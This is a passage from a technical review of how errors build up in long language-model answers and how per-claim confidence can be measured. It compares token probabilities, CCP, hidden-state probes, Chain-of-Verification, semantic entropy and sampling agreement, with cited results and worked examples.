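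The detector may also flag the problem too late. In the Rory Byrne biography, it might pass "Irish architect" and reject only the invented award several sentences later. New attempts at that sentence would still follow the word "architect", so the model might just name another architecture prize. Backtracking to an earlier point and rewriting everything after it could remove the original mistake, but the software would have to determine how far back to go, and it might discard correct sentences.

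When a model reasons before answering, errors can also be removed between the reasoning and the final answer. The model normally writes its answer with all of its reasoning in context, including the unreliable steps. The method in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) estimates how reliable each step is and uses the more reliable content in the answer. If the estimates are good enough, mistakes in the reasoning don't have to become part of the text that the final answer builds on.

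### One altered date and many corrupted units

Zhao and colleagues changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography and saw almost no effect on later accuracy, whereas corrupting DNA answers reduced it greatly. The number of errors partly explains the difference. Right after the first sentence, one false claim makes up a large part of the preceding text, but by the sixtieth claim it makes up less than 2%.

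That can't be the whole explanation. The altered first sentences were about 14 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If errors affected the biographies as strongly as they affected the DNA answers, with a slope of 42 points, the second sentence should have been about 6 points less accurate. It was only half a point less accurate, and with 183 biographies, the difference between the expected and observed drops is probably too large to be chance.

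The tasks themselves probably account for much of the rest. The same rule applies to every DNA unit, so each wrong unit is a bad example of how to write the next one. The claims in a biography have less in common, so getting Harrison Ford's birthday wrong gives the model no example of how to get his films wrong, and it can recall the films from his name.

Many errors might still affect a biography more than one error does. The comparison of career sections after short and long openings may not rule this out. The longer openings probably contained more errors, but if about one claim in six was false in both, the share of false claims stayed the same. The experiments by Amit and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues varied that share.

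A closer comparison would alter 10%, 30% or 50% of the claims in the first half of a biography without changing its length. The altered facts should have no bearing on the second half. If the second half got worse as the share of errors rose, self-conditioning would be a likely cause, because the model would have no earlier claim to support and no wrong value to carry forward.

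## Measuring confidence with the preceding text in view

A reader of a long answer needs to know which claims to doubt. One approach is to score each claim with the preceding text in view, which gives the claim's conditional confidence.

### Reasons to keep the preceding text

Many claims have no definite meaning on their own. "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" is true in a paragraph about *Ray* and false in one about *Walk the Line*. Xiao and Wang define hallucination so that which tokens count as false at each step depends on everything written so far. To score the claim without the paragraph, someone would first have to rewrite it to include the film's title, and that rewrite can introduce errors.

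Conditional confidence can also be measured for every claim, while sampling agreement often can't. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that new answers may differ so much that they never mention the claim. Four of the five sampled biographies of Rory Byrne left out the President's Award, perhaps because the model had low confidence in it or because the biographies covered other topics.

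A conditional score takes little extra computation, since the model has already computed its token probabilities by the time it has written the claim. Vashurin and colleagues rate the computation needed as low for most token-probability methods, medium for asking the model about its answer, and high for most sampling methods. A system can also act on a conditional score before the answer is finished, for example by stopping or searching for a source.

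### Token probabilities

The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of the words that make up a claim. If $C$ is the set of positions of those words and $x_{<j}$ is all the text before word $j$, then

$$\text{conf}(C) = \prod_{j \in C} P(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

To measure the model's confidence in each claim, the software splits the answer into claims, matches each claim to the words it came from, and multiplies the probabilities the model gave those words when writing them. Multiplying lowers the score of long claims. Ten words with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of 0.35, even though the model was fairly sure of every one.

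In an early test of a related measure, Xiao and Wang had a model describe tables from Wikipedia and ranked its sentences by average entropy, or how spread out its token probabilities were. Annotators judged 99.0% of the most certain sentences faithful to the table, compared with 41.3% of the least certain. But this model had the facts in its input, unlike one that writes a biography from memory.

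In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) separate three kinds of uncertainty that can lower the probability a model gives to its words. The probability may be split between (1) different things to write about next, such as a person's degree or year of graduation, (2) different ways to phrase the same claim, or (3) different answers to the same factual question. Only the third kind suggests a possible error.

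Their method, Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), tries to isolate doubt about the fact. For each word, it takes up to ten likely alternatives and puts each one in place of the original. A small language-inference model then compares the two versions. Let $E$ be the alternatives that entail the original wording, including the original word, and let $D$ be those that contradict it. The method ignores the rest, on the assumption that they would begin a different kind of claim. The score for the word is

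$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in E \cup D} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

Suppose a model has written "She was a" and continues with "physician". The probabilities here are made up.

| Possible next word | Probability | Relation to "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| physician | 0.30 | Original word |
| doctor | 0.20 | Same meaning |
| lawyer | 0.10 | Contradicts it |
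| member | 0.25 | Different kind of claim |
| graduate | 0.15 | Different kind of claim |

The token probability of "physician" is 0.30, but its CCP is (0.30 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10), or about 0.83. The token probability is lower mostly because other phrasings and topics were also likely. A claim's score is the product of its words' CCPs, with function words such as "was" counted as 1. If the claim were "She was a physician in Boston" and "Boston" had a CCP of 0.60, the claim would score 0.50.

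Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 famous people, using FActScore to label the claims. The table gives the AUROC for the English biographies.

| Model | CCP | Product of token probabilities | Asking the model whether the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13b | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Jais 13b | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

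CCP did best with every model, but an AUROC of 0.66 is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. Faulty labels may partly explain the low score, because FActScore agreed with human annotators on only 77.2% of a sample of 100 claims. Against the human labels for that sample, CCP reached 0.78 and the plain product 0.67. Fadeeva and colleagues didn't test calibration, so a CCP of 0.83 doesn't mean an 83% chance that the claim is true.

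Scoring added 3% to 8% to the time needed to write the biographies and compute the plain product, depending on the size of the inference model. These figures exclude the time taken to split the answers into claims, which the researchers did with GPT-4.

They also varied how much text they gave the inference model. The AUROC for Vicuna was 0.66 with the earlier words of the same claim, 0.64 with just the two words being compared, and 0.59 with the whole sentence up to that point. Given the whole sentence, the inference model tended to classify every alternative as having the same meaning, presumably because the two texts it compared shared nearly all their words. Only the comparison step changed in this test, and the token probabilities always depended on the entire preceding text.

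### Asking with the answer in view

Another way to get a conditional score is to show the model its own answer, pick out a claim and ask whether it is true. The score is the probability that the reply begins with "True". With the answer in view, the model can resolve references such as "the film" and may detect contradictions between claims.

The truth-question results in the table are poor, but they come from GPT-3.5 and open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Vashurin and colleagues note that earlier work found the method better than token probabilities for models of 70 billion parameters or more. Fadeeva and colleagues also don't make clear whether the models saw the whole answer or only the claim, so the scores don't show whether the context helped.

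A direct comparison would require asking the model the same question about a claim with and without the answer in view. No such comparison seems to be available for long answers. Zhang and colleagues came close when they asked GPT-4 about its false factors, but they did so only in new sessions. If GPT-4 had accepted the factors with its "No" still in view, that would have shown that the preceding text can distort the model's judgment of whether a claim is true, as well as the answer itself.

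### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which carries information the model may use for later tokens. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a statement is false. Hidden states may contain information that the final token probabilities don't show.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. They had several models write long answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each entity as supported or not. For token $i$, with hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$, the simplest probe computes

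$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens, because only part of the entity may be wrong, such as the last digits of a date.

On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for token perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities. A version that also slightly adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90. When Obeso and colleagues set its threshold to wrongly flag 10% of supported entities, this version caught about 72% of unsupported ones. These figures appear to pool entities from many answers, so they may overstate how well a probe finds the false entity within one answer.

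The labels were also imperfect. When the researchers inserted known errors into passages based on Wikipedia, their labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

A probe itself takes very little computation. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports computing its score with a single dot product in under half a millisecond. But it also runs the answer through a second model, which takes much longer, and it averages the hidden states over the whole response, so it can't pick out individual claims.

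Obeso and colleagues also used their probes to stop Llama-3.3-70B when a token's score became too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of a set of short factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping early raised its accuracy on the questions it answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of its correct answers.

The probes are less suited to relational errors, in which a claim links real things incorrectly. For example, Llama's output in a fresh session wrongly listed Byrne as a recipient of the Royal Gold Medal. The medal is a real prize for architects, so there is no invented entity to detect. Errors that follow from getting a person's profession wrong may often be relational.

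### High confidence after a false premise

The main objection to conditional confidence is that a false claim can be highly predictable after a false premise. Token probabilities measure how well a word fits the preceding text, which depends on both the facts and what the text already says.

Suppose the biography has called Byrne an Irish architect and now reads "he received an award for excellence in". The model might give a probability of 0.90 to "architecture" and a total of 0.05 to "engineering" and "medicine", which contradict it. The CCP of "architecture" is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If the opening had called him a car designer, the same word might have had a probability of 0.02. (These numbers are made up.) CCP can't correct for the false opening, because every probability in the fraction depends on it.

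The objection applies more to the prize's field than to its name. The word "architect" makes an architecture prize likely, but it doesn't determine which one. Llama named different prizes in different sessions, so its confidence in "President's Award" may have been low. A conditional score could therefore flag the name but miss that the field is wrong. An editor who replaced the name with that of a real architecture prize would still have a false claim.

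A false premise can also lower the score of a true claim. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o returned to the correct city, Cleveland, after an altered sentence had placed Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati. "Cleveland" fits the altered sentence less well than "Cincinnati", so a token-based score might favour the false city.

Earlier text doesn't always make confidence methods worse. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) put three earlier questions and answers before each new question. They tested 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with the methods that could run there. Only one method, based on attention, became clearly worse. But the earlier exchanges were separate questions, so a mistake in them would rarely have served as a premise for the next answer.

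Some methods of measuring confidence, especially those that used GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, got worse when Bakman and colleagues added an instruction to answer confidently. Text can therefore affect confidence scores even when it contains no information about the facts.

One response to the objection is that the warning comes earlier. If "architect" itself gets a low score, a reader who sees that score can distrust everything that depends on the claim. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does something similar for step-by-step reasoning, judging each step and also keeping a running estimate of whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. Other methods adjust a later claim's score to account for doubt about earlier ones. Both approaches work only if the model showed some doubt when it made the original mistake.

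### Whether hidden states still register the error

Defenders of probes also reply that the false premise may change what the model writes without changing what its hidden states contain about the facts. If so, a probe could mark the claim about the architecture award as false even when the token probabilities were high.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, provide some support for this. They gave models a series of worked examples with either correct or incorrect answers, then read off the prediction each layer would have made. The predictions were similar in the early layers but diverged sharply at a certain layer, after which accuracy with incorrect examples declined. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the decline to components in late layers that copy false information from the examples. The middle of the network might therefore contain signs of an error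 that the output doesn't show. However, Obeso and colleagues normally placed their probes about 95% of the way through the network, where the false text might already have had its effect.

The closest direct test comes from Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave Llama-2-7B school science questions with relevant facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and described these facts in the text as either correct or incorrect. They then scored right and wrong answers to each question using probes and the model's token probabilities.

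| Score | Facts called correct: right answers / wrong answers | Gap | Facts called incorrect: right answers / wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Probe trained without the facts in the text | 0.78 / 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Probe trained with the facts in the text | 0.92 / 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.20 |

When the text falsely denied the facts, the token probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The probes still separated them, but the gap shrank by about two-thirds for one probe and three-quarters for the other. This supports a weak version of the reply, in which hidden states still contain some information about the truth that is nearly absent from the token probabilities.

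It is unclear how much of the smaller gap is due to the false statements. The gap may be smaller only because the true statements were missing, and the reported average for questions without any facts can't settle this because it combines right and wrong answers. The false statements also came from the prompt, whereas in a biography the model would have written them itself.

Unrelated statements or random characters also shifted the probes' scores. For the probe trained without the facts, the shift was about as large as the one the relevant facts caused. For the probe trained with them, it was a little over half as large. Schouten and colleagues also found that the later layers of a model trained to follow instructions were more likely to treat earlier assertions as true than those of the ordinary version. Chatbots receive this kind of training, so their hidden states may be more easily affected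 by their own mistakes.

In another experiment, Schouten and colleagues moved the hidden states of the facts towards "false" along the direction that the probe had found. The scores of answers that followed from those facts fell by up to about ten percentage points. A probe's score for a later claim therefore depends partly on whether the model represents the earlier claim as true.

Newer evidence counts more strongly against the reply. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then gave the model written conversations, as if it had taken part in them. In one, the chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

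If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the researchers measured

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \bigl[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\bigr]$$

where $a^+$ is the factual answer and $a^-$ the non-factual one. The margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For questions related to the conversation, it became negative, which means that the probe rated the false answers as more factual than the true ones. This happened even though another model had written the conversation. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it clearly as a story.

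For the Byrne biography, this would mean a probe could fail on claims about his career but still work on unrelated facts. But the conversations were extreme cases of role-play, and the wrong word "architect" is a much weaker influence. One of the two main conversations was about whether the model is conscious, which makes it harder to say which answers are factual, though the chakra conversation mostly avoids this problem.

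Lampinen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that probing an earlier layer would help. The reversal appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the network, and continued through the later layers. Halawi and colleagues found that false examples took effect only after a certain layer, but a list of wrong answers may affect a model differently from a conversation in which it appears to hold false beliefs.

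A probe might also rate claims as less factual after a false premise. Lampinen and colleagues cite an argument by Ravfogel and colleagues that models come to represent truth partly because true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A probe that relied on this pattern could give the architecture award a low score just because the text around it was false. That would help catch snowballed hallucinations, but it would also lower the scores of true claims in the same answer.

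Direct tests of the reply seem to be rare, and none of these experiments covers long factual answers. Obeso and colleagues scored answers as the models wrote them, so their main results don't show how a probe would rate the same claim after different openings. Researchers could test this by inserting the same true and false sentences about Byrne after three openings: one that calls him an architect, one that calls him a car designer and one that leaves out his profession. They would need to compare each sentence's score across all three versions, because the false opening could change the scores even if the probe still ranked most true sentences above false ones.

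## Measuring confidence by asking about each claim separately

The main argument for isolated confidence is that the model has no earlier statement to agree with. Once a biography has called Rory Byrne an architect, the model is likely to say he won an architecture award, whether or not he did. If someone asks the model "What awards has Rory Byrne received?" in a new session, its reply depends only on the question and on what it learned in training.

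The case for separate questions is strongest for snowballed hallucinations, which a score conditioned on the preceding text may rate highly because they fit the earlier error. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in new sessions. Separate questions also work with any chatbot, because they require only its replies, not its token probabilities or hidden states. To get a score, a researcher can ask the same question several times and count how many replies agree with the claim. Fan and colleagues asked their questions about Byrne as part of one such method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification.

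### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) uses separate questions to correct answers rather than to score them. A single model writes a draft, writes questions that check the facts in it, answers those questions, and then revises the draft, all without searching the web.

The variants differ in what the prompt contains when the model answers the checking questions. The draft is always in the prompt when the model writes the questions. In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. In the two-step variant, it answers from a new prompt that contains the questions but not the draft. In the factored variant, it answers each question from a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor its other answers.

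Dhuliawala and colleagues tested these variants on Llama 65B, a 2023 model that had not been trained to follow instructions. In one task, the model had to list people in a given profession who were born in a given city. In another, it had to list members of a Wikipedia category, such as Mexican animated horror films. In a third, it had to write biographies. The table shows the percentage of listed items that were correct in the first two tasks and the FActScore for the biographies.

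| Variant | In view when the model answers | City lists | Category lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | Draft, all questions, earlier answers | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | All questions, earlier answers | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | One question | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with a separate comparison step | One question | – | – | 71.4% |

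(The 21% is doubtful, because the average numbers of right and wrong items reported for that variant would give 49%.)

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks, and helped slightly on a fourth that asked short factual questions with several answers. That consistency is better evidence than any single figure, because the list tests were small. The model answered 56 questions about cities and, after checking, gave only one or two names for each. The reported averages imply that about 23 of 78 names were correct with the joint variant, 21 of 59 with the two-step variant and 21 of 66 with the factored one. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The results don't clearly show that hiding the other answers as well made any further difference.

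In the biographies, hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and the comparison step added another 7.7. In that step, the model compares a fact from the draft with the new answer and labels the two as consistent, inconsistent or partly consistent. So in the factored variant, the model had often produced useful answers but failed to use them when it revised the draft. The full method lowered the average number of claims in a biography from 16.6 to 12.3, mostly by removing unsupported ones. Unsupported claims fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported claims fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

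Dhuliawala and colleagues also report a much larger gap. Only about 17% of the names in the original city lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. The missing draft can't explain the whole gap, because asking for a list is different from asking about one name. A model may have learned that Michael Bloomberg was born in Boston without being able to name politicians born there. Even so, the model had usable information about many of its own mistakes. If it answered correctly for every name that belonged on the list, it must also have answered correctly for about 64% of the names that didn't.

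These results come from one old model. A newer model might be better at detecting mistakes with the draft in its context, which would reduce the benefit of hiding the draft.

### Semantic entropy on biographies

Semantic entropy gives each claim a score based on how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the simplest version is

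$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The result is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups. On short questions, the method had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that treated different wordings as different answers.

Biographies are harder because a model that rewrites a sentence several times may describe the person's family one time and their profession the next. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model write six questions for each claim. GPT-4 then gave three short answers to each question. The researchers added the original claim as a fourth answer, calculated the entropy of the four answers, and averaged it over the six questions.

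For Byrne's profession, the claim was "architect", and Llama's separate replies were "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. Counting the claim with the replies gives two groups of two, with an entropy of 0.69. For his award, the claim was the President's Award, while two replies gave the Royal Gold Medal and one gave another medal. Those three groups have an entropy of about 1.04, so the award counts as the more doubtful claim.

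However, the formula ignores which group the claim belongs to. The entropy is 0.56 if two of the three replies support the claim and one contradicts it, but also if all three contradict the claim and agree with each other. A snowballed hallucination produces the second case when the model answers the separate questions correctly. Counting the replies that support the claim would distinguish the two cases.

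Farquhar and colleagues' method measures conditional confidence, although their overview could be mistaken for a description of isolated confidence because it describes asking the model new questions about each claim. Their prompts include the "text so far" both when a model writes the questions and when GPT-4 answers them. They also tell GPT-4 in the answering prompt that the next sentence of the text should answer the question. If a biography had opened by calling Byrne an architect, that word would be in GPT-4's prompt each time it answered a question about his awards.

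They tested the method on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the sampled answers. But the version without sampled answers included the text so far, and the sampled answers in the other version were written with that text in view, so the comparison can't show whether isolated questions would have done better. The biographies were also very short, at about 440 characters and seven claims each, which left little room for errors to build up.

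The method takes a lot of computation, since it needs 18 answers for each claim, or about 130 for one of these short biographies. An isolated version, which leaves the preceding text out of the answering prompt, would take no more. Researchers could compare the two versions on longer biographies to test directly whether the preceding text makes the scores better or worse.

### Questions without the preceding text

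Bakman and colleagues left out the preceding text when they adapted methods designed for short answers to work on long ones. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 50 biography prompts and 50 prompts about other topics. The model that wrote the questions saw the user's original prompt and the claim but not the rest of the answer. When a strategy called for a new answer, the model saw only the new question.

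They compared three strategies:

- **Original prompt.** Score the claim as if it were the whole reply to a prompt such as "Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue".
- **New question.** Write a specific question and score the claim as the answer to it.
- **New question and answer.** Write a specific question, have the model answer it, and score that answer. If it disagrees with the claim, mark the claim as highly uncertain.

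Writing a new question and answer generally worked best, and using the original prompt worked worst. All of the strategies leave out the preceding text, so these results show that a specific question helps, but not whether leaving out that text does. The best strategy may have done well partly because it checks whether the new answer agrees with the claim, which semantic entropy doesn't do directly. Asking five questions about a claim usually worked better than asking one, and averaging the five scores worked better than taking the highest or lowest.

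Even so, the methods were noticeably worse at ranking claims from long answers than at ranking answers to short trivia questions. Some of that difference may come from the labels. GPT-4o-mini labeled each claim in the long answers as correct or incorrect based on Google search results, while the trivia questions came with reference answers.

### Lost referents

Turning a claim into a separate question can remove information needed to understand it. For example, "Who directed the film?" doesn't identify the film. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by giving the model the text so far along with each question. Bakman and colleagues first have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the claims, replacing pronouns and partial names with full names.

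A full name doesn't always identify one person. A model asked which sport Dick Hanley took part in may answer about the football figure or the swimmer. An answer about the wrong man would make a true claim look doubtful.

The question may also miss the point of the claim, and Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions is the main source of errors in their method. One of Dhuliawala and colleagues' own examples has this problem. Their draft says that a war "followed in the wake of the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas", and the checking question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico. They say that the answer, 1836, should reveal an inconsistency. But Texas broke away from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845, so both dates are correct, and a model that followed this check would remove a true claim.

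### Leaked premises

Adding context to clarify a question can reintroduce an error from the original answer. "Which medal did this physicist win?" assumes that the person is a physicist and that they won a medal. A question about "the architect Rory Byrne" assumes that Byrne is an architect.

Bakman and colleagues print a biography of the actor Andrew Shue by Llama-3-8B that shows how easily this could happen. It says that he played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*, but Emilio Estevez played that part. An obvious checking question is "Which character did Andrew Shue play in *The Breakfast Club*?", but this assumes that he was in the film. Asking "Who played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club*?" avoids that assumption. Reversing the question like this works only when the claim identifies one person, so it would not help with the claim that Shue is a producer.

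A yes/no question contains the whole claim, which can lead the model to agree with it. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, and it correctly answered 29 July 1957. When they asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. On the category lists, the factored variant was 22% accurate with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. Models can also lean towards "no", as Song and colleagues found when they asked about facts the models didn't know. An open question avoids both biases because the model has to supply the fact itself.

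Farquhar and colleagues tell the model that writes the questions to avoid yes/no questions and specific facts from the claim, which helps keep the claim itself out of the question. An earlier error may still appear in the text so far, and these instructions don't exclude it.

### Errors that survive a new question

Asking about a claim separately won't expose an error if the model gives the same wrong answer again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection to Chain-of-Verification, which may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results fit this concern, since PerplexityAI, which searched the web, did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts but worse on more common ones.

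In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model can correct an error when asked differently. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions. When a model got one wrong, they asked again using paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, without adding helpful information. The table shows what happened to the wrong answers with about ten paraphrases, with and without an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

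| Result of asking again | Without that instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never correct and never uncertain | 36% | 4% |
| Never correct but uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |

(Kim and colleagues call the errors in the middle row "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use that word for wrong answers that change from one sample to the next.)

The 62% is a generous estimate of what models know, because an error counts as correctable if just one of many attempts gives the correct answer. In a test with 30 paraphrases, Gemma answered the typical question in this group correctly for only 17% of the paraphrases, and Llama for 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Asking a single new question would therefore often produce another wrong answer, even for a correctable error.

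But a wrong reply can still show that a claim is doubtful. If the replies to a separate question about the court date varied as much as the dates in GPT-4o's biographies of Nisar Ahmad Kakru, that would suggest the model didn't know the date, even if every reply was wrong. The 36% therefore overstates how many errors separate questions would miss, because it includes errors where the wrong answer keeps changing. Errors are hardest to catch when the wrong answer stays the same. For Byrne, separate questions would flag the President's Award but not the field of architecture, which was the same in every reply about his awards.

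Inviting the model to say "I don't know" lowered the share of errors with no sign of doubt from 36% to 4%. However, an error left that group if the model expressed uncertainty even once, so a single question might still get a confident wrong answer. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining 4% on average, though their results varied widely. Detectors that used hidden states were better at finding errors the model never corrected than errors it sometimes corrected. Combining such a detector with separate questions might therefore catch more errors than either would alone.

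These shares may not apply to claims in long answers. Snowballed hallucinations would raise the share that a model can correct, while obscure details near the end of a biography would lower it. When Sadi and colleagues asked separately for the first wrong fact, they found a share of 2 in 111, far below Kim and colleagues' 62%, although the 62% allows many attempts at each question.

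## Modelling how claims depend on each other

Conditional confidence assumes the preceding text is true, while isolated confidence ignores it. A third position is that a score should use the preceding text but allow for the chance that it is wrong. On this view, if a model had little confidence when it called Rory Byrne an architect, its score for the claim that Byrne won an architecture award should also be low, even if such an award would be plausible for an architect.

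### Carrying doubt forward

Suppose the first claim in an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. The second claim has a 0.9 chance of being right if the first one is, and a 0.1 chance if the first one is wrong. By the law of total probability, the overall chance that the second claim is right is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

The conditional score would be 0.9. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that the earlier claim is right, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that the later claim is right after a right one and after a wrong one. The marginal confidence is $pa + (1-p)b$, which is lower than $a$ by

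$$(1-p)(a-b)$$

So the adjustment is large only when the earlier claim is doubtful and the later claim depends strongly on it. In the example it is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. Zhao and colleagues found that the error rate in GPT-4o's biographies was only about 10 percentage points higher after a false claim than after a true one. With $a-b$ at 0.1, the same doubtful first claim would lower the second claim's score by only 0.04. The adjustment is therefore small for most neighbouring claims in such a biography. The main reason to make it is that some claims, such as a person's profession, affect much of what follows.

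The best score also depends on what the reader knows. The second claim's marginal score of 0.58 suits a reader who hasn't checked either claim. If an editor has confirmed the first claim, the second should score 0.9. If the editor has found the first claim false, the second should score 0.1.

How far doubt should spread depends on how the claims are connected. If each claim depends only on the one before it, with the same $a$ and $b$, the claims' chances of being right are 0.6, 0.58, 0.564, 0.551 and so on, approaching 0.5, and the opening claim has less effect on each later one. But if Byrne's firm, tower and award all depend directly on "architect", each has a 0.58 chance of being right, even if the award comes at the end. Claims in biographies often depend on a shared earlier claim like this, so the distance between two claims is a poor guide to whether one depends on the other.

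### Averaging over new answers

Nobody knows $a$ and $b$ for the claims in a real answer. Sampling agreement avoids the problem by having the model start again several times. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, give the usual formula. For $N$ sampled answers $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the score of claim $c$ is

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R_k \Rightarrow c]$$

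where the term in the sum is 1 if answer $R_k$ supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. If the new answers disagree about Byrne's profession, the award's score will drop, and nobody has to work out what the award depends on.

With only a few samples, the average is imprecise. Fan and colleagues use five, so the estimate for a claim that the model would write 60% of the time has a standard error of about 0.22. They also discard answers in which the model says it doesn't know, which removes some of the clearest signs of doubt. This probably explains why their data contain 235 biographies from GPT-4o rather than 250, five for each of 50 people.

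The method's main weakness is that it averages over what the model writes, not over what might be true. If every sampled biography opens with the same wrong profession, none of them shows what the model would have written after a different one. The profession gets a score of 1, and an award that follows from it in 90% of the biographies gets 0.9. Taking more samples would only estimate these misleading scores more precisely.

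The Byrne biography partly shows this. The claim that Byrne is an architect scored 0.60, and so did two vague claims that go with it, that he is a strong advocate for sustainable design and that he influenced architecture around the world. The claims about his invented firm and tower scored only 0.20, the lowest score possible for a claim taken from one of the five samples. Agreement between samples was therefore a clearer sign of error for the invented details than for the false premise behind them.

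Jiang and colleagues try to get more information from the same samples by drawing a graph with a point for each answer and each claim, and a line between a claim and every answer that supports it. Sampling agreement depends only on how many lines a claim has. Their preferred measure, closeness centrality, depends on how few steps separate the claim from all the other points. Support from an answer that shares many claims with other answers therefore tends to add more to a claim's score than support from an unusual answer.

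In their tests, which included biographies, this improved ranking by an average of 6.8% over existing methods, as measured by AUPRC, which is based on the precision of the highest-ranked claims. But the graph has no lines between claims, so it doesn't represent the award's dependence on "architect". Several false biographies that resemble each other would form a well-connected group, and their claims could score highly.

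*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (February 2026) tested many methods within one framework and found that sampling agreement matched or beat more complex ways of scoring claims. It probably doesn't include the method that Fan and colleagues presented in July 2026.

### Learning the correction from attention

Sampling takes a lot of computation, so some methods try to estimate the dependence from a single answer. One of them, Focus, comes from a 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied snowballing). As Vazhentsev and colleagues describe it, Focus raises the uncertainty of a token if the model attended to uncertain tokens when producing it. A simple formula of this kind is

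$$u_i = v_i + \gamma \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,u_j$$

where $v_i$ is the token's own uncertainty, $a_{ij}$ is the attention paid to earlier token $j$, and $\gamma$ sets how much uncertainty carries over. Suppose "architect" has an uncertainty of 2.0, and "architecture" has only 0.1 of its own. If the attention between them is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the uncertainty of "architecture" rises to 0.9. (These numbers are made up.)

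The penalty helps only if attention shows which earlier words a claim depends on. But a model may also attend to a word because of grammar, or because this helps prevent repetition. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that the right rule would be too hard to design by hand, so they train a small model to learn it.

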